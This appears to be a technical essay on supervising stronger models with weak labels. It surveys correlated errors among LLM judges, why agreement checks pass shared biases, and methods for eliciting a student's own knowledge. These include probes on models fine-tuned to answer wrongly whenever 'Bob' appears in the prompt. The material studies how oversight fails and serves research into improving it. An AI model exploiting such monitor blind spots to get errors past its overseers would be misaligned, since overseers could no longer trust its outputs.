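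### Repeated samples and reworded prompts

Another check is to ask the supervisor the same question several times and trust the labels that recur. When a language model gives a one-word verdict, this adds little to the confidence check, because the share of samples with a given verdict just estimates the probability the model assigned to it. Repetition can add more when the model reasons before it answers, because it may make a mistake in one chain of reasoning but not in the next.

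Taking the majority of repeated readings reduces errors only if the errors vary between readings. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of error at each reading, the majority of five readings is wrong on only 5.8% of pairs. But suppose the length judge picks the longer answer in an unequal pair with probability 0.95 at each reading. The majority of five then favors the longer answer 99.9% of the time, so the error rate on those pairs stays at about 50%.

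Rewording the question can help expose a judge's faulty rule if it changes something the rule depends on. A judge that always prefers the first answer will change its choice when the trainer swaps the two answers, and many evaluations run this test. A judge that prefers the longer answer passes, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. A trainer could catch this judge by trimming the longer answer without making it better or worse, but only a trainer who had length in mind would think to do so.

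Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much such variations affect the errors that models share. Nine language models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. It stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options or made the sampling more random. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. These results suggest that none of these variations makes models' mistakes less alike. The experiment does not measure how many errors a rewording would catch, because Kohli compared the models with each other in each condition, not each model with itself across conditions.

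### Agreement between supervisors

A second supervisor may add no more than a second reading by the first if both have the same bias. If three supervisors each mislabel 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They therefore agree on 52% of pairs, and only 1.5% of those labels are wrong (0.8/52). If all three instead always choose the longer response, and that choice is also right on 80% of pairs, they agree on every pair and 20% of the labels are wrong.

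| Panel of three judges, each 80% accurate | Unanimous labels in 10,000 pairs | Wrong among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with independent random errors | 5,200 | 80 | 1.5% |
| Two that follow length, one with random errors | 6,800 | 400 | 5.9% |
| Three that follow length | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The error rate in the middle row is 5.9%, the same as two judges with independent errors would leave, so the second length judge adds nothing to the first.

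Real judges that share a rule would also make random errors of their own, which can make the agreement check seem to work. Suppose three length judges follow the rule, but each also slips at random on 10% of the 6,000 ordinary pairs. Each is then wrong on 2,600 pairs, or 26%. Keeping only the unanimous labels discards 1,620 pairs and leaves 2,006 errors among 8,380, or 24%. This removes almost all the random slips, which would have cancelled out in training, but keeps all 2,000 errors that follow the rule, which the student can learn. Those errors made up 77% of each judge's errors before filtering and make up more than 99% of the errors that remain.

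The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, refines vote counting by estimating how often each judge makes each kind of error from the pattern of agreement alone, then weighting the votes accordingly. It makes the usual assumption that judges err independently. If a fourth judge who is always right joins three that choose by length, the fourth disagrees with the others on 2,000 pairs. The model fits this pattern best by treating the three as perfect and the fourth as wrong 20% of the time, so it gives the least weight to the only reliable judge.

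Li and Cai explain why no method that uses only the labels can fully fix this. Supervisor j's labels are gⱼ = f + eⱼ, the truth plus an error. The difference between two supervisors' labels is gⱼ − gₖ = eⱼ − eₖ, so any error they share cancels. If the shared error is c, the labels are the same as if the truth were f + c and the supervisors shared no error. Only information from outside the labels could rule out one of these possibilities.

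Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors and two possible truths that produce the same labels. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 unit larger than the supervisor's under one truth and 3 units smaller under the other. Any procedure that uses only the inputs and the supervisors' labels must be wrong about whether the student improves on the supervisor at least half the time under one of the two truths. The results are swapped for the second supervisor, so the choice of supervisor also matters.

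### How far real models share their errors

No two language models are as alike as the length judges above, so how well agreement checks work in practice depends on how often real models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

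| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

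Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, rather than because the models learned the same mistaken rule. In either case, a label check based on agreement will pass the errors the models share.

Raw agreement is hard to compare between pairs of models, because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for this with a measure called CAPA:

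κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. The chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that put the same average probability on the right answer as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68%. If a real pair with the same accuracy agrees on 84%, κₚ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Two judges that always pick the longer answer agree on every question, so their κₚ is 1.

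The researchers applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend. The result agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings, but part of their data came from the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent.

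Kohli expresses the correlation as a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are worth 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of the items. The best single model scored 71.8%, and Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7%, slightly worse than counting votes. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires the right answers, scored 72.2%.

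Using models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families (0.39) as within them (0.44), and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. All nine models got the same 51 of the 1,000 items wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the errors on these items, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of all the items. The models seem to share a bias towards that answer, which is closer to a systematic error than to random mistakes.

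Some of the models' shared "errors" in these figures may be reasonable readings, because the reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people, who on many items were far from unanimous. However, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli also tested them on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, as the length judge does. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer panels may do no better if errors grow more alike as models improve.

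Other tasks give broadly similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation between 13 judges of 0.49 on two sets of rated answers and 0.71 on a third, whose reference ratings came from GPT-4. By the formula above, any number of such judges would count for at most about 2.0 independent votes on the first two sets, or 1.4 on the third. Some of this correlation may come from judges recognising the same good answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Unforeseeable outcomes can also make forecasters wrong together, but they affect people as well.

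*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, the most popular wrong answer to each question would have drawn about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. A few of these questions may have a wrong answer key, which would look the same as a shared error.

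### Similarity between checker, supervisor and student

Shared errors also affect a model that checks another model's answers instead of voting alongside it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues similarly found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. A second model used to approve weak labels is therefore likely to approve the errors it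 would have made itself.

The same measure of similarity predicts how much a student gains from its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* ran a weak-to-strong experiment on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But much of this correlation reflected the gap in accuracy between the two models. With that gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain.

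The experiment also measures copying more clearly than overall agreement does, because the researchers separated the test items by whether a student trained on true labels got them right. They trained the students with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, so on the other 28% it gave the supervisor's wrong answer although it had the capacity to answer correctly. Some of these errors may have occurred because the student learned less from noisy labels, not because it copied the supervisor.

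The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor passed on, though some of the correct answers on questions with two possible answers are probably luck.

### What the checks achieve on ordinary errors

Confidence and agreement are still useful signals when errors do not all follow one shared rule. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. Keeping only the unanimous items would have removed most of the errors, but 9.1% of the remaining labels would still have been wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently.

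*Trust Functions* tested whether such selection produces better students. Its confidence check ranks labels by the log-probability the supervisor assigned to its answer, adjusted for length. A variant first shows the supervisor five worked examples. The agreement check keeps questions on which two weak supervisors give the same answer. Every method kept the same number of labels for a given dataset, so differences in the results reflect which labels each method chose. That number was based on how many labels the supervisor got right, which a trainer without true labels would have to estimate.

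The table covers the same five benchmarks. As before, each figure is a share of the improvement over the untrained student that training on true labels produces.

| Supervisor and student | Unfiltered | Confidence | Confidence after examples | Two supervisors agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 48.3% | 47.1% | 79.3% | 66.7% |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 12.2% | 17.6% | 55.4% | 39.2% |
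| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 79.1% | 86.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 82.9% | 93.4% | 75.0% |

For the largest OLMo2 student, the confidence check added 0.4 points of accuracy to the unfiltered result and raised the recovered share only a little. Checking for agreement between two supervisors added 2.0 points and more than tripled the recovered share. A trust score that *Trust Functions* trained on verified labels did better than either check. The gains from the two checks mean that at least some of the small supervisors' natural errors came with low confidence or disagreement. The experiments included no planted errors, so these gains do not show how the checks would handle errors that follow a rule.

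Adding five examples to the prompt improved the confidence check for every student in the table. The supervisor's confidence evidently depends on how the trainer asks for it, and a poor result without examples may partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

For the three Qwen3 students, selection by agreement was worse than no filtering. Two small models may agree mainly on easy questions, which teach a capable student little, or they may agree because they make the same mistakes. The students' accuracies alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

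The results also varied by subject. On chess puzzles, the Qwen3-0.6B supervisor found the best move only 6.9% of the time, yet selecting its most confident moves raised the 4B student's accuracy from 27.0% to 36.9%, slightly above the 36.3% it reached with true labels. On mathematics, with Gemma3-1B supervising Llama3.1-8B, the student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on unfiltered labels, and 41.3% after training on the most confident labels. It scored 44.2% when labels were selected by the confidence the supervisor stated in words, and 51.7% with true labels. With 500 test problems, some of these differences may be noise, but selecting labels by either kind of confidence did not improve the student.

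## Using the student's prior knowledge against the labels

The small-loss rule removed all 2,000 of the length judge's errors when the student recognised good answers and had not yet learned the judge's rule. A pretrained student may start in that state. A trainer could therefore collect its verdicts before training it on any weak labels, and treat each disagreement between a verdict and a label as a sign that the label is wrong.

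### Disagreement before training

How well this works depends on whether the student shares the judge's bias. The table compares three untrained students. All three pick the better answer in 85% of the 6,000 ordinary pairs, but they differ in the 4,000 pairs whose answers are very unequal in length. The first is right in 85% of those too, whichever answer is longer. The second favours longer answers, so it is right in 95% of the unequal pairs where the longer answer is better and in 30% of the others. The third always picks the longer answer in the unequal pairs.

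| Student before training | Disputes the label, unequal pairs | Disputes the label, other pairs | Error rate after dropping disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 50% | 15% | 4.2% |
| Some length bias | 17.5% | 15% | 16.7% |
| Follows length | 0% | 15% | 22.0% |

The labels start with an error rate of 20%. The check lowers that rate a great deal for the first student and a little for the second, but raises it for the third. Let r₁ be the share of wrongly labelled pairs that the student judges correctly, and r₂ the same share for correctly labelled pairs. With two possible verdicts, dropping the disputed labels lowers the error rate exactly when r₁ + r₂ > 1. The sum is 1.70 for the first student, 1.18 for the second and 0.89 for the third.

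The first student's disagreements can also help reveal the judge's rule. This student disagrees with 29% of the labels from either judge, but the disputed pairs are spread evenly when the judge makes random errors and concentrated among the very unequal pairs when the judge favors length. A trainer who looked for what the disputed pairs have in common could discover the length bias without having suspected it. With the second student, the two rates are 17.5% and 15%, and the disagreements reveal almost nothing about the rule.

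Whether real students judge well enough before training depends on their size. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. Without fine-tuning, most models answered poorly. The largest did much better, and with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt they rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Results were worse when the five examples had weak labels, but the largest students still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

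### An early test with pretrained language models

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, showed that pretraining makes a model much better at finding wrong labels in text. They fine-tuned a language model on one part of a dataset and ranked the labels in another part by the model's loss on them. The baseline was confident learning with a simpler classifier. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, they flagged as many labels as they expected to be wrong. Crowd workers confirmed that 69% of the labels flagged by an ensemble of three fine-tuned models were wrong, compared with 41% for the baseline. Because the models were fine-tuned on noisy labels before being tested, these results are only a partial guide to what an untrained student could do.

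The advantage was much smaller for errors that many people shared. Chong and colleagues built two test sets from tweets in which experts had tagged each word with its part of speech. In the first, they replaced 5% of the expert tags with conflicting tags from individual annotators. In the second, they used the majority vote of a crowd, which differed from the expert tags on 20% of words.

| | Individual annotators' errors | Crowd majority's errors |
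|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Flagged labels that were wrong, baseline | 36% | 44% |
| Flagged labels that were wrong, pretrained models | 66% | 48% |
| Accuracy measured on the noisy test labels | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy measured after correcting flagged test labels | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of the same kind of model on expert labels | about 93% | 82.0% |

Random flagging would be right 5% of the time in the first set and 20% in the second, so the pretrained models had an easier task on the crowd's errors and still did worse. After the flagged labels were corrected, accuracy measured on the first test set almost exactly matched accuracy measured on the experts' labels. On the second, measured accuracy was still more than six points too high, because the models had learned the crowd's mistakes and the check had left most of those mistakes in place. The two sets differ in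 error rate as well as in the kind of error, so the gap is not purely an effect of shared errors. But Chong and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the losses. The losses on human errors overlapped heavily with those on correct labels, while the losses on random errors were separate from them.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

A trainer can also use the student's judgement during training, without discarding any labels. Burns and colleagues do this with their auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question x, it is

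L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x)).

- CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when its two arguments are equal.
- f(x) is the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) is the probability in the weak label. The first term is therefore ordinary training on weak labels.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own verdict rounded to certainty. It is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise.
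- The threshold t is the value that half of the student's probabilities in the current batch exceed. This prevents the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, and it assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common.
- α sets how much the student's own verdict counts. It rises from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Training with this loss is the same as training on a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the length judge gives the better answer in an unequal pair a probability of 0.05, and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.05. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.76, so the student's prediction hardly changes.

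The formula works the same way when the student is mistaken. The table gives the target for the better answer in three cases, all with α = 0.75 and a threshold near 0.5.

| Case | Student | Weak label | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right, label wrong | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Student wrong, label right | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Student has learned the judge's rule, label wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

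In the second row, a correct and confident label barely moves the student from its error. The third row is worse, because the loss drives the student to be more certain of the wrong answer than the judge was. A student can reach that row early in training, because α is still small and the weak labels dominate the loss. If the student learns the length rule in those first steps, its own verdicts will already follow the rule when α grows and the loss gives them more weight.

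The confidence loss often worked very well on natural errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR over the 22 language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. The student agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It also overfitted less to the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, stopping at the best point rather than the one chosen using weak labels would have raised PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

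The gains depended on a large gap between the student and the supervisor. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It also failed to help, or did harm, on datasets where larger models score worse even with true labels. The method helped little on most tasks when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict. The threshold is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out most tasks that require free text. Burns and colleagues tried a variant that multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities and needs no threshold. It beat plain training on two tasks but did much worse than the main version.

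For reward modelling, they had more success when they first trained the student to predict the text of the chat answers, good and bad alike, without showing it which ones people preferred. They aimed to make the qualities relevant to the task more prominent in the student's representations. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same preparation. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that would not be available to a trainer supervising a more capable model.

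### Choosing between the student's label and the supervisor's

The confidence loss gives the student's prediction the same weight on every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to each question, called P(IK) for "I know", and uses the weak label only when that probability is low.

1. They take a different dataset that has true labels, usually the science exam questions in ARC.
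2. The student answers these questions, and they mark each one by whether the answer was right.
3. They train the student, with an added output, to predict that mark from the question.
4. On the new task, the student's own answer becomes the training label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8. Elsewhere the weak label stays, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

The adjusted label is 0.9 times the weak label plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels in the batch. This adjustment can reverse a weak label only if the label was between about 0.44 and 0.56. A confident error, such as the length judge's 0.05, can rise to at most 0.145. Therefore, only the student's own answers can correct confident errors.

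The experiments used Qwen-14B as the student, with GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The table gives PGR on three of the language datasets.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
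| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective training did best in every row, although its lead over the confidence loss was sometimes small. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the student trained with the confidence loss scored below its GPT-2 supervisor, but the same loss nearly doubled PGR when Qwen-1.8B supplied the labels.

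Selective training had an advantage in this comparison, because the other methods had no true labels from ARC. Lang, Huang and Li ran a control that trained on the same ARC questions but used only weak labels for the new task. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the control reached 0.64, 0.33 and 0.30 on the three datasets. Choosing between labels therefore accounts for a gain of about 6 to 15 points, and the extra training data accounts for some of the rest.

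The method also requires P(IK) to remain accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the chance that a question the student gets right receives a higher P(IK) than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. An estimator trained only on ARC had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, which is also about science, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA, but only 0.48 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Even an estimator trained on GSM8K reached only 0.69 there.

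None of these experiments used a supervisor with a planted rule. With the length judge, the method would help if the student could identify the bad long answers and P(IK) was high for those pairs. If the student also preferred long answers, P(IK) would have to be low for those pairs even though the student's verdicts were confident. A record of right and wrong answers to science questions provides little basis for learning this.

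### Unsupervised elicitation

Unsupervised elicitation methods try to obtain the student's knowledge directly, without using the weak labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), presents each claim to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal activations for both. It then looks for a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A representation of truth should satisfy this condition, because a claim and its denial can't both be true.

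Many features other than truth also meet CCS's requirement that a probe be consistent and confident. When two answers differ in length, one reply to the claim "the first answer is better" agrees with the length rule and the other contradicts it. A probe that tracks agreement with the rule is therefore just as consistent and confident as one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that CCS can settle on such features, for instance whether a claim matches the opinion of a character in the prompt.

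Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods for this weakness, using Llama 3.1 models with no training beyond pretraining. In the simplest method, they asked the model which claim was true, which is the check for disagreement before training described above. In another, they put the model's own answers into the prompt as examples and repeated this several times. The rest were linear probes, including CCS and one that uses the direction along which the two versions of a claim differ most. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, in which the trainer fits a probe to true labels on an easier task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, and applies it to a harder one.

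In the first experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. The researchers gave one randomly chosen solution an irrelevant distinguishing feature.

| Planted feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor in the prompt agrees with the solution's answer | More than 10 points |
| The solution has extra punctuation | At most about 5 points |
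| The solution is in the past or future tense | At most about 2 points |

Each row used the same model and problems, so the model's knowledge of mathematics stayed constant and only the prominence of the competing feature changed. Canavan and colleagues conclude that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, and that unsupervised methods are therefore more likely to find it instead of the truth.

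The second group of experiments used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a set of political statements with fact-checkers' ratings, to which the researchers added a political leaning that was unrelated to accuracy. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's answers still did when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the model had to say whether a comment was sexually explicit. For every method except the one that repeatedly reused the model's own answers, the results matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

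These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to use the student's own judgement to overrule a biased supervisor. In LIAR, the prompt stated plainly which question the model should answer, but most methods found the other question. A preference for long answers, or for answers that agree with the reader, could be just as prominent.

### Combining several probes

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, the truth might still be the second or tenth most prominent. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the main directions of variation in the activations. They weighted the probes in two ways. The first counted a probe positively if it agreed with the running total on more than half of the items and negatively otherwise. The second gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy number comparisons. They also fitted a single probe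 to the CCS objective and the easy labels together.

These methods sometimes helped. In the LIAR experiment, when the prompt asked for accuracy, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation gave answers that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. But no combination was reliable across the tests. A correction that another team had designed for distracting features did not appreciably improve results on the problems with the professor, and rescaling the probes to have equal influence made the ensembles worse.

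Weighting by consensus can also strengthen a wrong answer when several probes pick up the same misleading feature, as happens with a panel of judges that all favor longer answers.

Canavan and colleagues also examined unbalanced data, another difficulty that a trainer would face. They asked models to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after seeing a set in which 99% or all of the examples were harmless. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use that set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Unbalanced data did not always hurt. On GSM8K, two of the unsupervised probes did as well or better when every solution in their training set was wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right.

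The other difficulty was that the student could also be confident on questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics with statements of political values and measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that the scores had the same distribution on both. Every method without access to the labels stayed below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. A trainer who let a confident student overrule the supervisor would therefore also let it do so on matters of opinion.

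Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes. They did not fine-tune any model or try a weak-to-strong method, although they note that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble the objectives they tested. Their figures for unsupervised probes are also somewhat inflated, because they used the true labels to decide which end of each probe's direction means "true", which an unsupervised probe cannot determine.

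### Probes on models trained to make systematic errors

A student that has learned its supervisor's rule may still represent the right answer internally. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for sums, a result counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high. For pairs of sentences, the rule used words such as "not" or "never" to determine whether the second contradicted the first.

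The researchers then fitted linear probes to the activations and tested them on Bob's hardest questions. In the most demanding version, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions, assuming that a trainer can verify easy answers and knows the model is truthful there. They scored the probes with a version of PGR based on AUROC, where 0 is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels and 1 is the score of a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts.

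| Probe | Fitted to | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on claims with both replies | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.68 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| Main direction of difference | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.15 |
| Main direction of difference | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 0.36 |

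The model's activations still encoded the truth when it gave Bob's answers. A probe trained on true labels in Bob's prompts did almost as well as one trained in Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867. Finding the truth without those labels was harder. The best probe recovered 0.86 of the gap for sentence pairs and 0.81 for addition, but only 0.40 for SciQ's science questions. When Mallen and colleagues tested probes on Bob's questions without also making the questions harder, the best probe recovered 0.89 of the gap on average.

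The last two rows are closest to a trainer's usual situation. An unsupervised probe fitted to a mixture of truthful and untruthful prompts recovered far less than the same probe fitted to truthful ones, even though the researchers used true labels to decide which end of its scale meant "true". This may be because Bob's rule was now also in the data, competing with the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the true ones. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method required a set of questions on which the model was known to be truthful, but no examples of Bob's behaviour.

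Two features of this design make the truth easier to recover than from the length judge's student. Half of the training used correct labels, which encouraged the model to keep its representation of the right answer, and the name in the prompt marked when to use it. The length judge's student gets a single set of labels and no such marker. Its 6,000 ordinary pairs would work well as truthful examples, since their labels are all correct and length does not decide the verdict, but the trainer would need to know which pairs these are. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students of real weak supervisors also kept information about the right answers in their activations, which the team read out using true labels.

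### When prior knowledge helps

All these methods require the truth to be more accessible to the student than the supervisor's rule. Llama's knowledge of arithmetic was enough when the distraction was a change of tense, but much less useful when it was a professor's opinion. A student could generally know a subject better than its supervisor and still fail on the items that matter, where the rule and the truth disagree.

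Existing experiments may make a student's knowledge look easier to bring out than it will be in harder cases. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in their language datasets, with answers at a human level or better. A student judging work that no person can evaluate would have had no such examples to learn from.

The trainer can't tell from the student's confidence whether its disagreement with the labels before training is useful, because that confidence may come from knowledge of the subject or from a bias it shares with the supervisor. The usefulness of the disagreement depends on r₁ + r₂, which depends on how often the student is right about wrongly labelled items. To estimate this sum, the trainer needs some items whose true labels are known.

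## What verified labels add, and how many are needed

A verified label is one the trainer has confirmed is correct without relying on the weak supervisor, such as by running a program, waiting for an outcome or paying an expert to work through the item. Verified labels usually cost far more than weak ones, so it matters what the trainer can learn from them but not from weak labels, and how few are enough.

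### Two truths behind the same labels

Agreement checks cannot distinguish the truth from an error that all the supervisors share. More generally, if each label is the truth f plus a supervisor's error e, then adding any function h to f and subtracting it from every supervisor's e leaves all the labels unchanged, because (f + h) + (e − h) = f + e.

If h is the error of the judge that follows length, the truth becomes whatever the judge decided, and the error disappears. In that world, when two answers differ greatly in length, the longer one is always better. A trainer would see the same 10,000 pairs and labels in either world, and any student trained on them would give the same outputs.

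The example from Li and Cai mentioned earlier, in which training helps under one truth and hurts under the other, works as follows. Each item has three independent features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Two supervisors give the labels

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The student can represent u and z but not v. It therefore outputs 2u + z when trained on supervisor 1's labels and −2u + z when trained on supervisor 2's. The truth is ½u + v in the "plus" world and −½u − v in the "minus" world.

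The mean square of a weighted sum of these features is the sum of the squared weights. In the plus world, supervisor 1's error is 1.5u + z, so its mean squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student's error is 1.5u + z − v, which gives 4.25, because the student leaves out the supervisor's v term, which was correct. In the minus world, the supervisor's error is 2.5u + z + 2v and its student's is 2.5u + z + v. The mean squared error falls from 11.25 to 8.25 because the v term that the student leaves out was wrong.

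| Squared error | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of an equal mix of both | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mix | 2 | 2 |
| Student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |

The best mix of the two supervisors also depends on the world, with supervisor 1 weighted 5/8 in the plus world and 3/8 in the minus world. Using the wrong world's mix raises the student's error from 2 to 3. An equal mix limits the increase to 0.25 in either world, and no method can guarantee a smaller increase without verified labels.

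The trainer needs very little extra information to tell the plus world from the minus world. One exact verified label would be enough, because the two possible truths have opposite signs on every item. It would also determine the student's gain over supervisor 1, which is 1 − 2 × (the average of f × v), where the average is +1 in the plus world and −1 in the minus world. Real trainers have more than two possibilities to consider, but they too need to estimate only a few averages involving the truth, not the truth on every item.

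These exact results concern squared loss and a single linear learner that trains on every supervisor's labels. Li and Cai leave other losses as an open question. The shifting argument is more general, since it also applied to the length judge's verdicts.

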